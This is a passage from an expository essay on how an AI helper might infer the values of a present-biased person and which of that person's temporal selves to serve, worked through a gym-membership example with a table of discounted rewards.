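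Evidence other than choices can supply some of the missing assumptions. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it probably values being vaccinated. If someone who avoids the gym wants lower blood pressure and believes exercise would help, the benefit of exercising is probably not zero. But this method requires knowing what the person believes, and a belief that something would help does not show how much it would help.

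People can also say what they want. *What are biases anyway* distinguishes the preferences people state from those their actions reveal and those they hold as inner judgements. Taking what people say at face value also requires assuming that it is accurate. A present-biased person may sincerely say on Monday that they want to go to the gym later in the week, then sincerely say when the time comes that they don't.

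### Which self to help

A program that has learned the reward function, the discount function and how the person plans still has to decide how to use them. In the gym example, all the selves have the same reward function and differ only in how they weigh the dates. This table shows how each self values the rewards still to come under each plan. In the last row, the helper moves 3 units of the benefit to the day of exercise, perhaps by arranging for a friend to come along.

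| Plan | Before buying | At the gym | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and exercise | 1 | −1 | 30 |
| Buy and exercise, with 3 of the benefit moved forward | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27 |

One option is to serve the person's **long-run preferences**, which favour exercising because the undiscounted total is 13. The best argument for this is that the person's selves agree with it when the choice is far enough away. Skalse and Abate prove that a hyperbolic discounter who compares two policies from a sufficient distance ranks them as someone who did not discount would, provided their undiscounted totals differ. In the gym example, one day is enough, since exercising tomorrow is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. Only the self at the door objects, and even that self would favour a visit next month.

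But the self at the door is also the one who has to exercise. Chatterjee and Garrett treat impatience as a genuine preference, and on that view a helper that overrides it imposes a judgement the person does not share at the moment of choice. Long-run preferences are also hard to learn from behaviour, as the table of two indistinguishable reward functions showed.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, observes that models with a different self in each period leave open which self's preferences to favour, and proposes a model with two lasting systems. A fast system seeks immediate pleasure, while a deliberate system pursues the person's goals but needs effort to overrule the fast one. Programs that assume such people are rational can misread them and suggest changes that make them worse off. Peysakhovich acknowledges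 that the model gives a clear standard for helping only if the deliberate system's goals are the person's true ones. This assumption again favours long-run preferences.

A helper could instead serve the **present self**, meaning whoever is making the decision now. This respects the person's authority over their own life and requires no theory about which of their wishes are authentic. The present self's preferences are also easier to infer, because choices directly reveal how that self ranks the available actions.

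The difficulty is that the present self keeps changing. Before buying a gym membership, the person wants the helper to make sure they exercise, but once at the gym they want it to let them off. If the helper can make binding arrangements, the first self to give instructions controls all the later ones, so the outcome depends on when the person started using the helper. If it can't, it will help a naive person buy a membership one day and go home the next, which leaves the first self worse off and benefits nobody.

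The most cautious option is for the helper to act only where **all the selves agree**. They agree that buying a membership and going home is no better than staying at home, so the helper could warn a naive person against buying one. It would not take sides on whether to exercise, because one self objects. It would never advise sacrificing one self's wishes to another's, but a single reluctant self could block something that every other self wants, and people often seek help because of such conflicts.

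The helper can do more if it can change the options. All three selves, including the one at the gym door, prefer the plan in the last row to staying at home. But to propose that plan, the helper has to know that exercise brings a later benefit large enough to bring forward, and a sophisticated person's refusal to join the gym is equally consistent with a benefit of 0 or 30.
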